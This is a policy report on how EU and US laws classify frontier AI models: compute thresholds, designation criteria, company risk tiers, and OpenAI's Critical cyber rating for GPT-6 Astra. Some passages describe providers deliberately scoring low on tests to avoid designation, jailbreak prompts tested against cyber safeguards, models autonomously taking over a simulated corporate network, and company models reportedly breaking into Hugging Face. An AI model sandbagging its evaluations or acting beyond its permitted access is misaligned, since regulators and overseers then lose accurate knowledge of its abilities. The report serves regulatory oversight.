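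A developer can't reset the compute count simply by reusing or enlarging its own earlier model. The European Commission counts the compute used to train any weights that the developer builds in, and California counts the original training run together with later changes. The one-third rule does give some leeway to a company that builds on another company's model.

Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher" model, is harder to catch. Suppose the teacher has 500 billion parameters and took 10^26 FLOP to train. A student with 20 billion parameters learns from 5 trillion of the teacher's tokens. Training the student takes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and producing the tokens takes another 5 × 10^24, at two operations per teacher parameter for each token. The total under the EU rules is 5.6 × 10^24, little more than half the threshold, because the teacher's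 own training doesn't count. If the tokens are public, producing them doesn't count either, and the total falls to 6 × 10^23.

According to JD Supra, the first version of New York's RAISE Act covered a distilled model if the computation cost more than $5 million, and California has no such rule. This student model would probably have fallen outside New York's rule too, because its computation would cost about $4 million at the price given earlier.

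Erben and colleagues answer these objections by treating the threshold as a first filter, which only has to pick out most of the models that deserve a closer look, at low cost. A regulator can find the rest by other means. This works reasonably well in the EU, where the Commission can designate a small model if its abilities match those of the most advanced ones, but the Commission first has to learn that the model exists. A student model below 10^25 FLOP triggers no notice, so the Commission would depend on test results, outside experts or its own inquiries.

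### Computation spent when people use the model

A model can also become more capable after training, with no change in its training compute, if it spends longer on each question. It may write out a long chain of reasoning, or try many answers and keep the best. Suppose a model has a one-in-ten chance of writing a working attack on a certain computer system. If its attempts are independent, 30 of them give it about a 96% chance of at least one success, and the attacker will know which one worked because it opens the system.

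Ansari describes a hypothetical model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, that matches one trained with 10^26 by doing extra computation during use. Ansari compared the AI Act, a revoked American executive order and a non-statutory British code, and found in September 2026 that none imposes a duty based on computation during use. The comparison omits California, New York and South Korea, but California's SB 53 defines a frontier model solely by training compute, and New York copied that definition.

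The finding concerns which models the rules cover. Once the EU classifies a model as posing systemic risk, its provider must assess the risks from its use. A good evaluation would give the model time to reason and make repeated attempts. The gap is therefore widest for models that stay below the threshold.

Erben and colleagues exclude this kind of computation from the threshold because, in their view, the businesses that use a model decide how much is used. That is only partly true, since OpenAI built extended reasoning into its own o1 model, and a developer that sells such a feature can estimate how much computation it adds. A stronger, practical reason to exclude it is that no developer can total it up before release, because one customer may ask for a few seconds of reasoning and another for a week.

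The argument that thresholds work as a first filter is again stronger in Europe than in the United States. Ansari accepts training thresholds as a useful way to pre-screen models but considers them insufficient alone. If a small model's reasoning produces dangerous results, the Commission can respond by designating the model. California has no such power over a model below 10^26 operations. Its legislators acknowledged in the opening findings of SB 53, as AGORA reproduces them, that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

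## Designating a model, and contesting the result

Under Article 51(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This applies even to models that took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. An alert doesn't oblige the Commission to designate the model. The panel had only recently met for the first time when enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026).

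The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek gave an early reason for having this power. In 2025 it became famous for a model that it said cost a fraction of what its rivals had spent. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, a Commission spokesman said DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He added that the AI Office could designate models based on their capabilities.

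Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notification. Suppose a model crosses 10^25 FLOP in January, its provider doesn't notify the Commission, and the Commission designates the model in June. According to the Commission, the provider has owed the systemic-risk duties since January and may be fined for failing to notify. If the Commission instead designates a model below that threshold in June because of its capabilities, the provider's duties start only when it learns of the decision.

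### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

When the Commission decides whether a smaller model is equivalent to the most advanced ones, it must consider seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act.

| Criterion | How it bears on the decision |
|---|---|
| Number of parameters | A rough sign of capability, since a small recent model can outperform a large old one |
| Quality or size of the training data | Includes quality, which a compute figure leaves out |
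| Training compute, or the estimated cost, time or energy of training | A model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP is a stronger candidate than one at 10^23 |
| Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each | Allows a comparison with other models of the same type |
| Results of tests, including the model's autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use | The most direct evidence of what the model can do |
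| High impact on the EU market due to reach | Presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU |
| Number of registered end users | No figure given |

The law assigns no weights to the criteria, and only one of them includes a number. If a model is made available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, the Commission presumes that its reach gives it a high impact on the market, but not that it poses systemic risk. If a developer makes a cheap, mediocre model available to 12,000 such businesses, the Commission still has to decide whether the model is equivalent to the most advanced ones.

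The word "registered" can also exclude businesses that download a model's published weights and run them on their own servers, because they may never register with anyone. A model that half of Europe's software companies use could therefore have no registered business users.

Lawyers could argue about whether reach alone is enough to designate a model. Article 51(1)(b) refers to capabilities "or" impact, and the European Commission has said that some models behind the state of the art may pose systemic risks because of their reach or their scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. But the Act's definition ties every systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. The Commission could therefore defend designating a widely used model more easily if the model also did well in tests.

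### Measuring capability and reach

In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, released six studies by outside experts. Two propose ways to measure capability and reach, but neither is Commission policy.

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine the results of several public tests into one score. Their worked example uses MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), the hardest level of MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). They took 33 models' results on these tests and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of results along which the models differ most. This combination accounts for 69% of the variation:

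**score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25**

Each test result is a fraction between 0 and 1. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o got 0.735, 0.439, 0.476 and 0.902, for a score of about 0.98 (0.99 with unrounded weights). A regulator could choose GPT-4o as its reference model and treat any model that scores at least as high as having high-impact capabilities. The example dates from February 2025, and by July the same authors thought a stronger reference model would be more realistic.

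The score would classify some models differently than the EU's compute threshold does. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about four times the threshold, but its score of 0.52 would miss the cut-off. DeepSeek-V3 would be well above the cut-off, at 1.83.

DeepSeek-R1 is better at reasoning than V3, but it scored −2.66, worse than a small Llama model from 2023. It kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this fault and present the table only as an illustration. Still, a regulator that relied on that test run would have cleared one of the most capable models on the list.

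A provider that wanted to avoid designation could deliberately score low on the tests. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid providers to train on the test questions, whether to raise the score or to lower it. If the regulator got a substantially better result with the methods the provider claimed to have used, the regulator's result would prevail. The researchers also expect the desire for good publicity to discourage deliberately low scores, since companies use the same tests to advertise their models.

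Röttger and colleagues propose measuring a model's reach by counting the people who directly interact with it. This would include someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who reads an AI-written article. Every organisation that offers a model to more than some thousands of users, including companies that host other developers' models, would report its monthly users. The authority would then add up the figures for each model and might treat reach as a factor once the total was in the millions. Röttger and colleagues leave open whether the AI Act allows anyone to demand these reports.

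This count would include models that the Annex XIII figure misses. Suppose a developer sells access only to one company, whose app has three million users. The developer has one registered business user, far below the 10,000 needed for the presumption, but the app's owner would report three million people. Röttger and colleagues reject easier measures such as download counts and surveys. A download count doesn't show how many people use each copy, and surveys are limited because most people don't know which version of a model they are talking to.

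### The case for designating ESM3

Neither measure works well for a specialised model. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves warn that programming tests would not be a good guide to biological capabilities. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines one such model, EvolutionaryScale's ESM3. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and the model fills in the rest. This is useful for designing medicines and vaccines, but it might also help someone design a biological weapon.

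Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier: designing the agent, building it, learning from tests and turning it into a weapon. Modest help with several steps can have a large combined effect. If an attacker had a 50% chance at each step, the chance of completing all seven would be 1 in 128. Raising the chance at four steps from 50% to 60% would roughly double that, to 1 in 62.

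This evidence is thin. Qureshi and colleagues based subjective judgements on ESM3's documentation and did not test them experimentally. They acknowledge that their model treats obtaining materials, getting into a laboratory and avoiding detection as a single step. An attacker who can't get past that step gains nothing from a better design. Qureshi and colleagues also cite Peppin and colleagues, who consider today's biological tools unlikely to add much to real-world danger.

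The compute figure looks wrong too. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens. The usual formula gives only 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP for one pass through that data, so the model would have needed about 165 passes to reach that figure. The figure fits the largest version much better, which has 98 billion parameters and would have needed only two or three passes.

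The mix-up affects the argument because the case for designation needs a model that is both widely accessible and trained with a lot of compute, and these qualities belong to different versions. The smallest version is the one that anyone can download, but on the lower estimate its training compute falls well short of the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model. The largest version is above that figure, but people can use it only through EvolutionaryScale's own service, which has safety filters.

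The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and even the largest version of ESM3 may not be one. It might qualify because the Act's preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters and large-scale training should count as general, and because ESM3 can do several jobs, such as inventing new proteins, predicting their shapes and labelling their functions. However, the Commission's usual test requires a model to generate language, or images or video from text, and ESM3 does neither. The Commission also gives models of weather or physical systems as examples that are too narrow to qualify.

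Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the guidelines give no clear basis for covering biological models. But they overlook the guidelines' exception for unusually versatile models, so a model's inability to generate language does not rule it out. The remaining question is whether several tasks that all concern proteins count as the "wide range" of tasks that the Act requires. EvolutionaryScale could reasonably argue that they are a single speciality.

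The best argument for designation is that Annex XIII explicitly mentions biological sequences, so legislators evidently had in mind some models that process them. But they may have been thinking of a general-purpose model that also processes sequences, which would be easier to designate than a model that processes only sequences.

Qureshi and colleagues suggest four remedies. The Commission could interpret "general-purpose" broadly and designate ESM3 now, or rewrite its guidelines to include models that are versatile within one field. Legislators could amend the Act so that a model need not be general-purpose to be designated, or they could rely on other laws, such as export controls. Qureshi and colleagues prefer combining designation with new guidelines, which would be quick. But guidelines can't widen the Act's definition, and a court might reject the Commission's reading. An amendment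 would be slower but legally much safer. None of these remedies would retrieve the copies of ESM3's smallest version that people have already downloaded.

### Rebutting the presumption

When a provider notifies the European Commission that its model meets the compute threshold, it can argue that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. The Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption of systemic risk into question.

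The argument most likely to succeed is that the model's capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models. (Safeguards don't count, because the underlying risk remains.) The provider should submit test results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. Developers can make such forecasts by training smaller versions and projecting the trend. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability:

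- the model's design, number of parameters, and types of input and output;
- the amount of training data, how the provider selected and processed it, and the training methods;
- the tools the model will use and how much text it can handle at once.

Suppose a company plans to train a translation model with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. Based on smaller versions, it expects the finished model to score 40% on tests where the leading models score 90%. That forecast is a plausible rebuttal, because the model is only just over the threshold and scores far below the leading models. If the company planned to use 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the same forecast would be less persuasive, since the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold.

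Timing makes a rebuttal harder because Article 52 provides for a provider's arguments to accompany its notification to the Commission, which is often due before training starts, when the provider has only forecasts. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced models at that time, so a provider can't succeed by predicting that its model will soon be out of date.

If the Commission is inclined to reject the provider's arguments, it must send the provider a draft decision, hear its response and let it see the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, but the provider has to meet the systemic-risk duties in the meantime, so it has no reason to submit a weak rebuttal just to gain time.

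If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, for example if further training lifts the translation model's results from 40% to 80%. The Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also do so if the provider's information turns out to be misleading, and it can still designate the model later under Annex XIII.

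### Asking for reassessment

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can request a reassessment six months after the decision. It must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider can ask again six months later. For example, if the Commission designated a model on 1 March 2027, the provider could apply from 1 September. If the Commission then confirmed the designation on 1 December, the provider could apply again from 1 June 2028.

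A large fall in the number of users might count as a new reason. A provider that claims the Commission misread the original test results would have to go to the EU courts, because that claim would not be a new reason.

Article 52 gives the right to request a later reassessment only to providers of models designated under Annex XIII. A provider whose model entered the class by crossing the compute threshold has no matching right, even if competing models have long since overtaken its own. This difference is hard to justify, because the Commission has examined the designated model individually but may have classified the other on compute alone.

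### Designation by number of users: ChatGPT

The Digital Services Act has a much simpler test. The Commission designates an online platform or search engine as "very large" if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

| | AI Act, Annex XIII | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A general-purpose model | An online platform or search engine |
| Test | Seven criteria without weights | 45 million average monthly users in the EU |
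| Main evidence | Technical data, test results and user numbers | User numbers that the company declares |
| Start of duties | When the provider learns of the decision | Four months after notification |
| Way out | Reassessment, for new reasons | Falling below 45 million users |

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to its *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI must comply with the additional duties by January 2027, including assessing and reducing risks to elections, fundamental rights, minors and users' mental well-being.

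OpenAI had declared about 159.1 million average monthly users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. The Commission had begun its assessment by October 2025, when the figure was about 120 million (Euronews, 2025). It took another ten months to reach a decision, although the number of users was never in doubt.

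The delay probably arose because legislators wrote the Digital Services Act before chatbots became popular, so the European Commission had to decide what kind of service ChatGPT is. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it can search the web but also answers without searching. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) treats the status of ordinary chat as unresolved, but argues that OpenAI may have to assess it anyway, as a system related to the search engine. Even when a numerical threshold is clear, there can be disputes about which users to count.

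Leaving the class is easier than under the AI Act. The Commission can remove a service that falls below 45 million users, as it did with the adult site Stripchat (PPC Land, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, 2026).

ChatGPT's designation applies to the service, not the models behind it, so it doesn't put any GPT model in the AI Act's systemic-risk class. It does cover much of the harm that worries Röttger and colleagues, such as a popular chatbot's slow influence on public opinion. It also gives approved researchers a right to request data from OpenAI that could provide better evidence of that influence.

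The remaining gap concerns models that reach people through many small services. If 500 apps with 500,000 users each run on the same model, up to 250 million people use it, but no app comes near the 45 million users at which the Digital Services Act applies its heaviest duties. The model would have 500 business customers, far below Annex XIII's figure of 10,000. Röttger and colleagues propose adding up the users of each model, which would show how many people it reaches.

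### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has not made designation a priority. It can update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act, but in February 2026 *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported on an internal document that listed the designation criteria among the rules to be postponed in favour of more urgent work. The Commission can still designate a model under the existing criteria, but providers just below the compute threshold have little guidance on how it would weigh a model's parameter count against its number of users or its test results.

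Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). These powers would help it build a case for designation, since it no longer has to rely on what a provider chooses to publish. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers (*Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*).

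The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The office asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions about the duties in Article 55, so it must already have a working view of which providers those are.

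Staffing may limit how many smaller models the AI Office can examine. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before enforcement began. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit. A small team will naturally start with the providers that have notified it, whereas finding a dangerous model below the threshold means searching among many harmless ones. The office has opened channels for whistleblowers, complaints and companies that build on other providers' models, and a tip from one of these may be its most realistic way to learn of such a model.

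Whether the European Commission has formally designated any model under the AI Act is unclear. It named none when it announced the start of enforcement in August 2026. Claims that a particular model is "designated" need care, because a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP normally enters the systemic-risk class without a Commission decision. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, but a model's presence on that list would not prove designation, because the list must also include models that entered the class through their compute.

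## Reclassifying a model as its capabilities grow

The EU's AI Act has no class above systemic risk, so a model already in that class can become far more dangerous without changing its legal status. In British government tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took over a simulated corporate network that OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed to take over, yet both models almost certainly belong to the same EU class. Developers make finer distinctions in their safety frameworks, which define tiers of danger and set out what the developer will do when a model reaches each one.

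### Tiers and acceptable risk

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires measurable tiers, based on what a model can do, for the four risks that providers must always assess. Reaching a high tier does not by itself stop a release, because the provider decides separately whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. A model that could carry out a major cyberattack may therefore be in the top tier and still be sold, if the provider can justify its belief that customers won't be able to use that ability.

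The provider must leave a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities, models can improve after the tests, and attackers can get around safeguards. Suppose a provider's second tier of cyber risk begins when a model completes 50% of a set of simulated attacks, and a new model completes 44%. If the provider's past tests have understated its models' abilities by up to ten percentage points, it should treat the new model as second-tier.

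Testers must try to get as much out of the model as a capable attacker could, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Under the Code, 20 business days is adequate for most tests. If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the provider must reduce it before proceeding. This rule covers development and use as well as sale, so a provider may have to interrupt a training run.

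### When a provider must assess a model again

A provider makes its first full assessment before it puts the model on the market. It must update the assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code gives these examples:

- a condition that the provider had named in advance as undermining its case has come about;
- the model's abilities or behaviour have changed, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation per question;
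- people are using the model differently, or companies are building it into different products;
- the model or a similar one has caused a serious incident or a near miss;
- better test methods, or other developments, suggest that the earlier results were wrong.

Computation during use can trigger a new assessment here, although it doesn't count towards the Act's threshold for systemic risk. Under the rule on similar models, a company may also have to reassess its own models after a competitor's accident.

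A provider that deliberately changes a model must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time". It must also update its report on its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or it will release a more capable model within a month. The six-month rule matters less for a company that releases models often. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, so the second release required an assessment long before six months had passed.

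### Models similar to ones already assessed

Many new models are cheaper or slightly altered versions of existing ones, and assessing each from scratch would waste effort. The Code lets a provider do less if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The provider must know the reference model well, and that model must have been fully assessed or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to occur, must score no more than negligibly higher on relevant tests, and must have no other known feature that materially increases the risk.

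The comparison applies to one risk at a time. A model that is no better at hacking than its predecessor but much better at biology could qualify for cyber offence only. The provider can then skip outside evaluation of that risk. If the reference model later turns out to be unsafe, the provider has six months to find another reference model or do the work it skipped.

*Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, illustrates a borderline case. The older GPT-5.5 had also found the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol found, so Irregular did not consider them evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol had reached a new threshold. OpenAI could at least have argued that the two models posed a similar cyber risk, but it could not have argued this for GPT-6 Astra, which did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in Irregular's tests.

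Small increases could also add up. If a provider compares each new model with the one before it and the score rises by half a point each time, the tenth model would score five points above the original reference model. The provider would have to show each time that the risk had not materially increased, but the Code does not expressly require it to compare each new model with the original.

### Forecasting the next tier

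For each risk that has tiers, a provider must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. The estimate is a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the provider must explain its assumptions. A company whose best model is in the second of four cyber tiers might give a 30% chance of reaching the third within six months and a 75% chance within a year.

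Such a forecast gives the AI Office time to prepare its own tests and the provider time to build safeguards, but it can go out of date before the provider's next scheduled review of its framework. The Code requires a review every twelve months, or sooner if something material changes. OpenAI released the first model it treated as having "High" cyber capability in February 2026, and by early August it could not rule out that its next model was "Critical", the level above.

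The Code sets no accuracy standard for forecasts, so a provider could comply with a uselessly wide range, such as "between three months and five years". Providers may also draw on joint forecasts, which could correct one provider's optimism or lead all of them to the same mistaken date. Because the AI Office receives every signatory's framework, it could discourage vague forecasts by comparing each one with what happened.

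### How a company's framework acquires legal force

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the AI evaluation group METR, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025. Most of these frameworks began as voluntary promises. California's SB 53 made them enforceable against large developers by requiring each to publish a framework, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and to follow it. If a company promises to encrypt the weights of every model in its top tier but leaves one model's weights unencrypted, it has broken the law even if nobody steals them. New York's RAISE Act will also make these frameworks enforceable once it takes effect.

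The EU reaches a similar result less directly. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a signatory must carry out the measures in its own framework. The European Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the Code when it enforces the AI Act against them. One framework can serve both legal systems, and METR (2025) has published an example based mainly on the Code and partly on SB 53.

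A side effect of enforcing a company's own promises is that its lawyers have reason to prefer "appropriate safeguards" to a list of specific ones, because it is easy to break a precise promise and to prove that it was broken.

Companies can also change their promises. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is only partly right that tiers fixed in advance prevent a provider from adjusting its tolerance for risk just before a release. The Code requires a confirmed framework at least two weeks before a model goes on the market, but lets providers update their frameworks. They must record what changed and why, and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a material change and its justification within 30 days. Both sets of rules allow a company to move a threshold but make it harder to do so unnoticed.

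### Three companies' thresholds

The Future of Life Institute (2025) listed the versions of the frameworks that the main developers were using in November 2025. The table compares three of them.

| Danger | OpenAI, version 2 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | High: meaningful help for novices in making known threats. Critical: help in creating highly dangerous new ones | Significant help for people with basic technical training, with a higher threshold for helping state programmes | Enough help for attackers with low or medium resources to add harm on a severe scale |
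| Cyberattacks | High: removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: attacking hardened targets without human guidance | No formal threshold, but continued investigation | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | High: like giving every researcher a strong assistant. Critical: far faster progress or superhuman research | Doing the work of an entry-level researcher, with a higher threshold for dramatic acceleration | Substantially faster AI progress, or full automation of a research team |
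| Manipulation | No threshold | No threshold | Systematically changing beliefs and behaviour where the stakes are high |

Companies often revise these documents. Anthropic has since reorganised its policy around regular risk reports, although OpenAI was still using the same Critical test for cyberattacks in September 2026.

The companies' thresholds measure different things. OpenAI's cyber levels describe what the model can do, so testers can check them fairly directly. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much harm the model would add, which also depends on how many attackers there are and how well their targets defend themselves. So a model rated "High" at one company can't be matched to a tier at another without redoing the assessment. The Code requires signatories to define tiers for both cyber offence and manipulation, which reduces some differences in coverage, but each company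 still chooses where its tiers begin.

### OpenAI's cyber ratings in 2026

OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human intervention, find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working exploits for them. A model also gets this rating if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

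| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI releases the first model that it treats as High |
| Before August | OpenAI rates GPT-5.6 Sol as High |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out a Critical rating for Astra, then in development |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra as Critical, its first model at that level |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 10–13 November | The UK AI Security Institute tests a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra |
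| Mid-November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical |
| 1 December | The institute publishes its results |

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a precautionary approach. Before settling the model's rating, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. By September it had stronger evidence. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

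Outside tests also showed a large improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra had a 63% success rate on easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate rose from 15% to 30% on medium challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "elite" group.

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a harder test of whether a model can carry out a complete attack. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls and no planted way in. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute spent five months building it and expected it to remain unsolved for much longer than it did.

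| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. It might still fail in future runs, but a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row.

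The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that there was also no security team watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Switching off the safeguards was the right choice for measuring capability, which is what OpenAI's levels describe. The lack of defenders and the setup error are more serious limitations, because a real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours. The results therefore support the Critical rating, as the institute concluded, but they do not show how often a customer could use the public version to attack a defended company.

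GPT-6.2 Astra needed about a third of its predecessor's time and 40% of its cost, but its rating stayed at Critical because OpenAI's framework has no higher level. An attacker with $10,000 could have paid for about 23 median runs of the older model or about 59 of the newer one, so the newer model could threaten many more targets.

### Which legal duties changed

The Critical rating did not move Astra into a new statutory class. OpenAI's duties under Article 55 of the AI Act stayed the same, as did the maximum fine for breaking them. Neither the EU nor California had to approve the release. California's reporting duties also stayed the same because they apply to every new frontier model, whatever its rating. The British results do not directly affect any of these duties.

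Once OpenAI rated the model Critical, its own framework required stronger safeguards during development and before release, and SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow that framework. If OpenAI had kept the rating at High, California could not easily have punished it for leaving those safeguards out.

OpenAI has also signed the Code, under which Astra could not count as similar to GPT-5.6 Sol for cyber offence, so it needed a full assessment of that risk, including outside evaluation if OpenAI could find qualified evaluators. The Code also requires a framework to define at least one tier that the model has not reached. A framework whose highest cyber tier is Critical no longer meets this requirement, so the version OpenAI gives the AI Office needs a higher one. OpenAI must then also forecast when its models will reach that tier.

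OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical, and two days after confirming that it was. The company argued that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. In its tests with prompts designed to defeat those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker with an independent 8.5% chance on each attempt would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. OpenAI itself judged whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and the refusal rate alone isn't enough to check that judgement because the company also monitors accounts and filters requests.

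### Moving down: Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also try to make a model less dangerous. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

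Moonshot's change doubled the number of tasks the model failed, but cancelled only about a sixth of its improvement over the previous model. If a tier began at 85%, the change would move the model into a lower class, even though its score was still almost two and a half times its predecessor's. This is a good reason to judge a reduction by the abilities that remain rather than by how far the score fell.

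Removing an ability from a model matters more for EU classification than teaching the model to refuse, because safeguards don't help a provider contest the presumption of systemic risk. The distinction is less clear in the Code, which lists filtering training data as a safety mitigation. Weakening one ability probably wouldn't take a model out of the systemic-risk class, since its other abilities remain and removing data afterwards doesn't reduce the compute used in training.

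The reduction may not last either. According to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the model's weights became public on 4 November. Anyone with enough computing power can now train the model on the missing material, so it would be safer to classify the model by what it could do after such retraining.

### Models kept inside a company

A developer may use its strongest model for months before releasing it, or never release it. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the AI Act may still apply to unreleased models. Andrš notes that, by OpenAI's account, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role when the company's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

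The text of the Act supports arguments both for and against covering a model that a company uses only internally. It defines the provider of a general-purpose model as someone who places it on the market, and it excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. On a literal reading, a model that never leaves the company has no provider. However, the Act's preamble exempts a company's own model only if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that writes much of the code for a commercial chatbot might not qualify for this exemption.

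The argument is weaker for a model that only helps researchers design its successor. No customer depends on it directly, and a court might treat the work as research. Yet a failure in such a model could spread into later models. The preamble's test depends on whether a model matters to outsiders, which is hard to prove if only a later model reaches them.

The Code goes further for companies that have signed it. Its definition of "use" includes a signatory's own use, their frameworks must account for models still in development, and the rule against proceeding with unacceptable risks applies before any sale. A signatory must describe in its reports how it uses a model to develop or supervise other models. But it must send the AI Office a full report only when it places the model on the market, so the AI Office may learn little about a model that the signatory never sells.

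California's SB 53 requires large developers to cover internal use of their models in their frameworks. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) confirms that the company's framework requires safeguards for Astra even when it is used internally. California can therefore enforce those safeguards before a model is released to the public, although the company still decides which tier the model is in.

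### Can companies grade their own models?

A company that defines the tiers, runs the tests and interprets the results can easily be lenient. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) objects that the AI Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Some choices that look technical are also judgements about which mistakes are worse. When OpenAI tested what Astra could do, it counted refusals as successes because it assumed the model was able but unwilling. This makes the model look more dangerous, and a company that counted refusals as failures could report a lower level for the same model.

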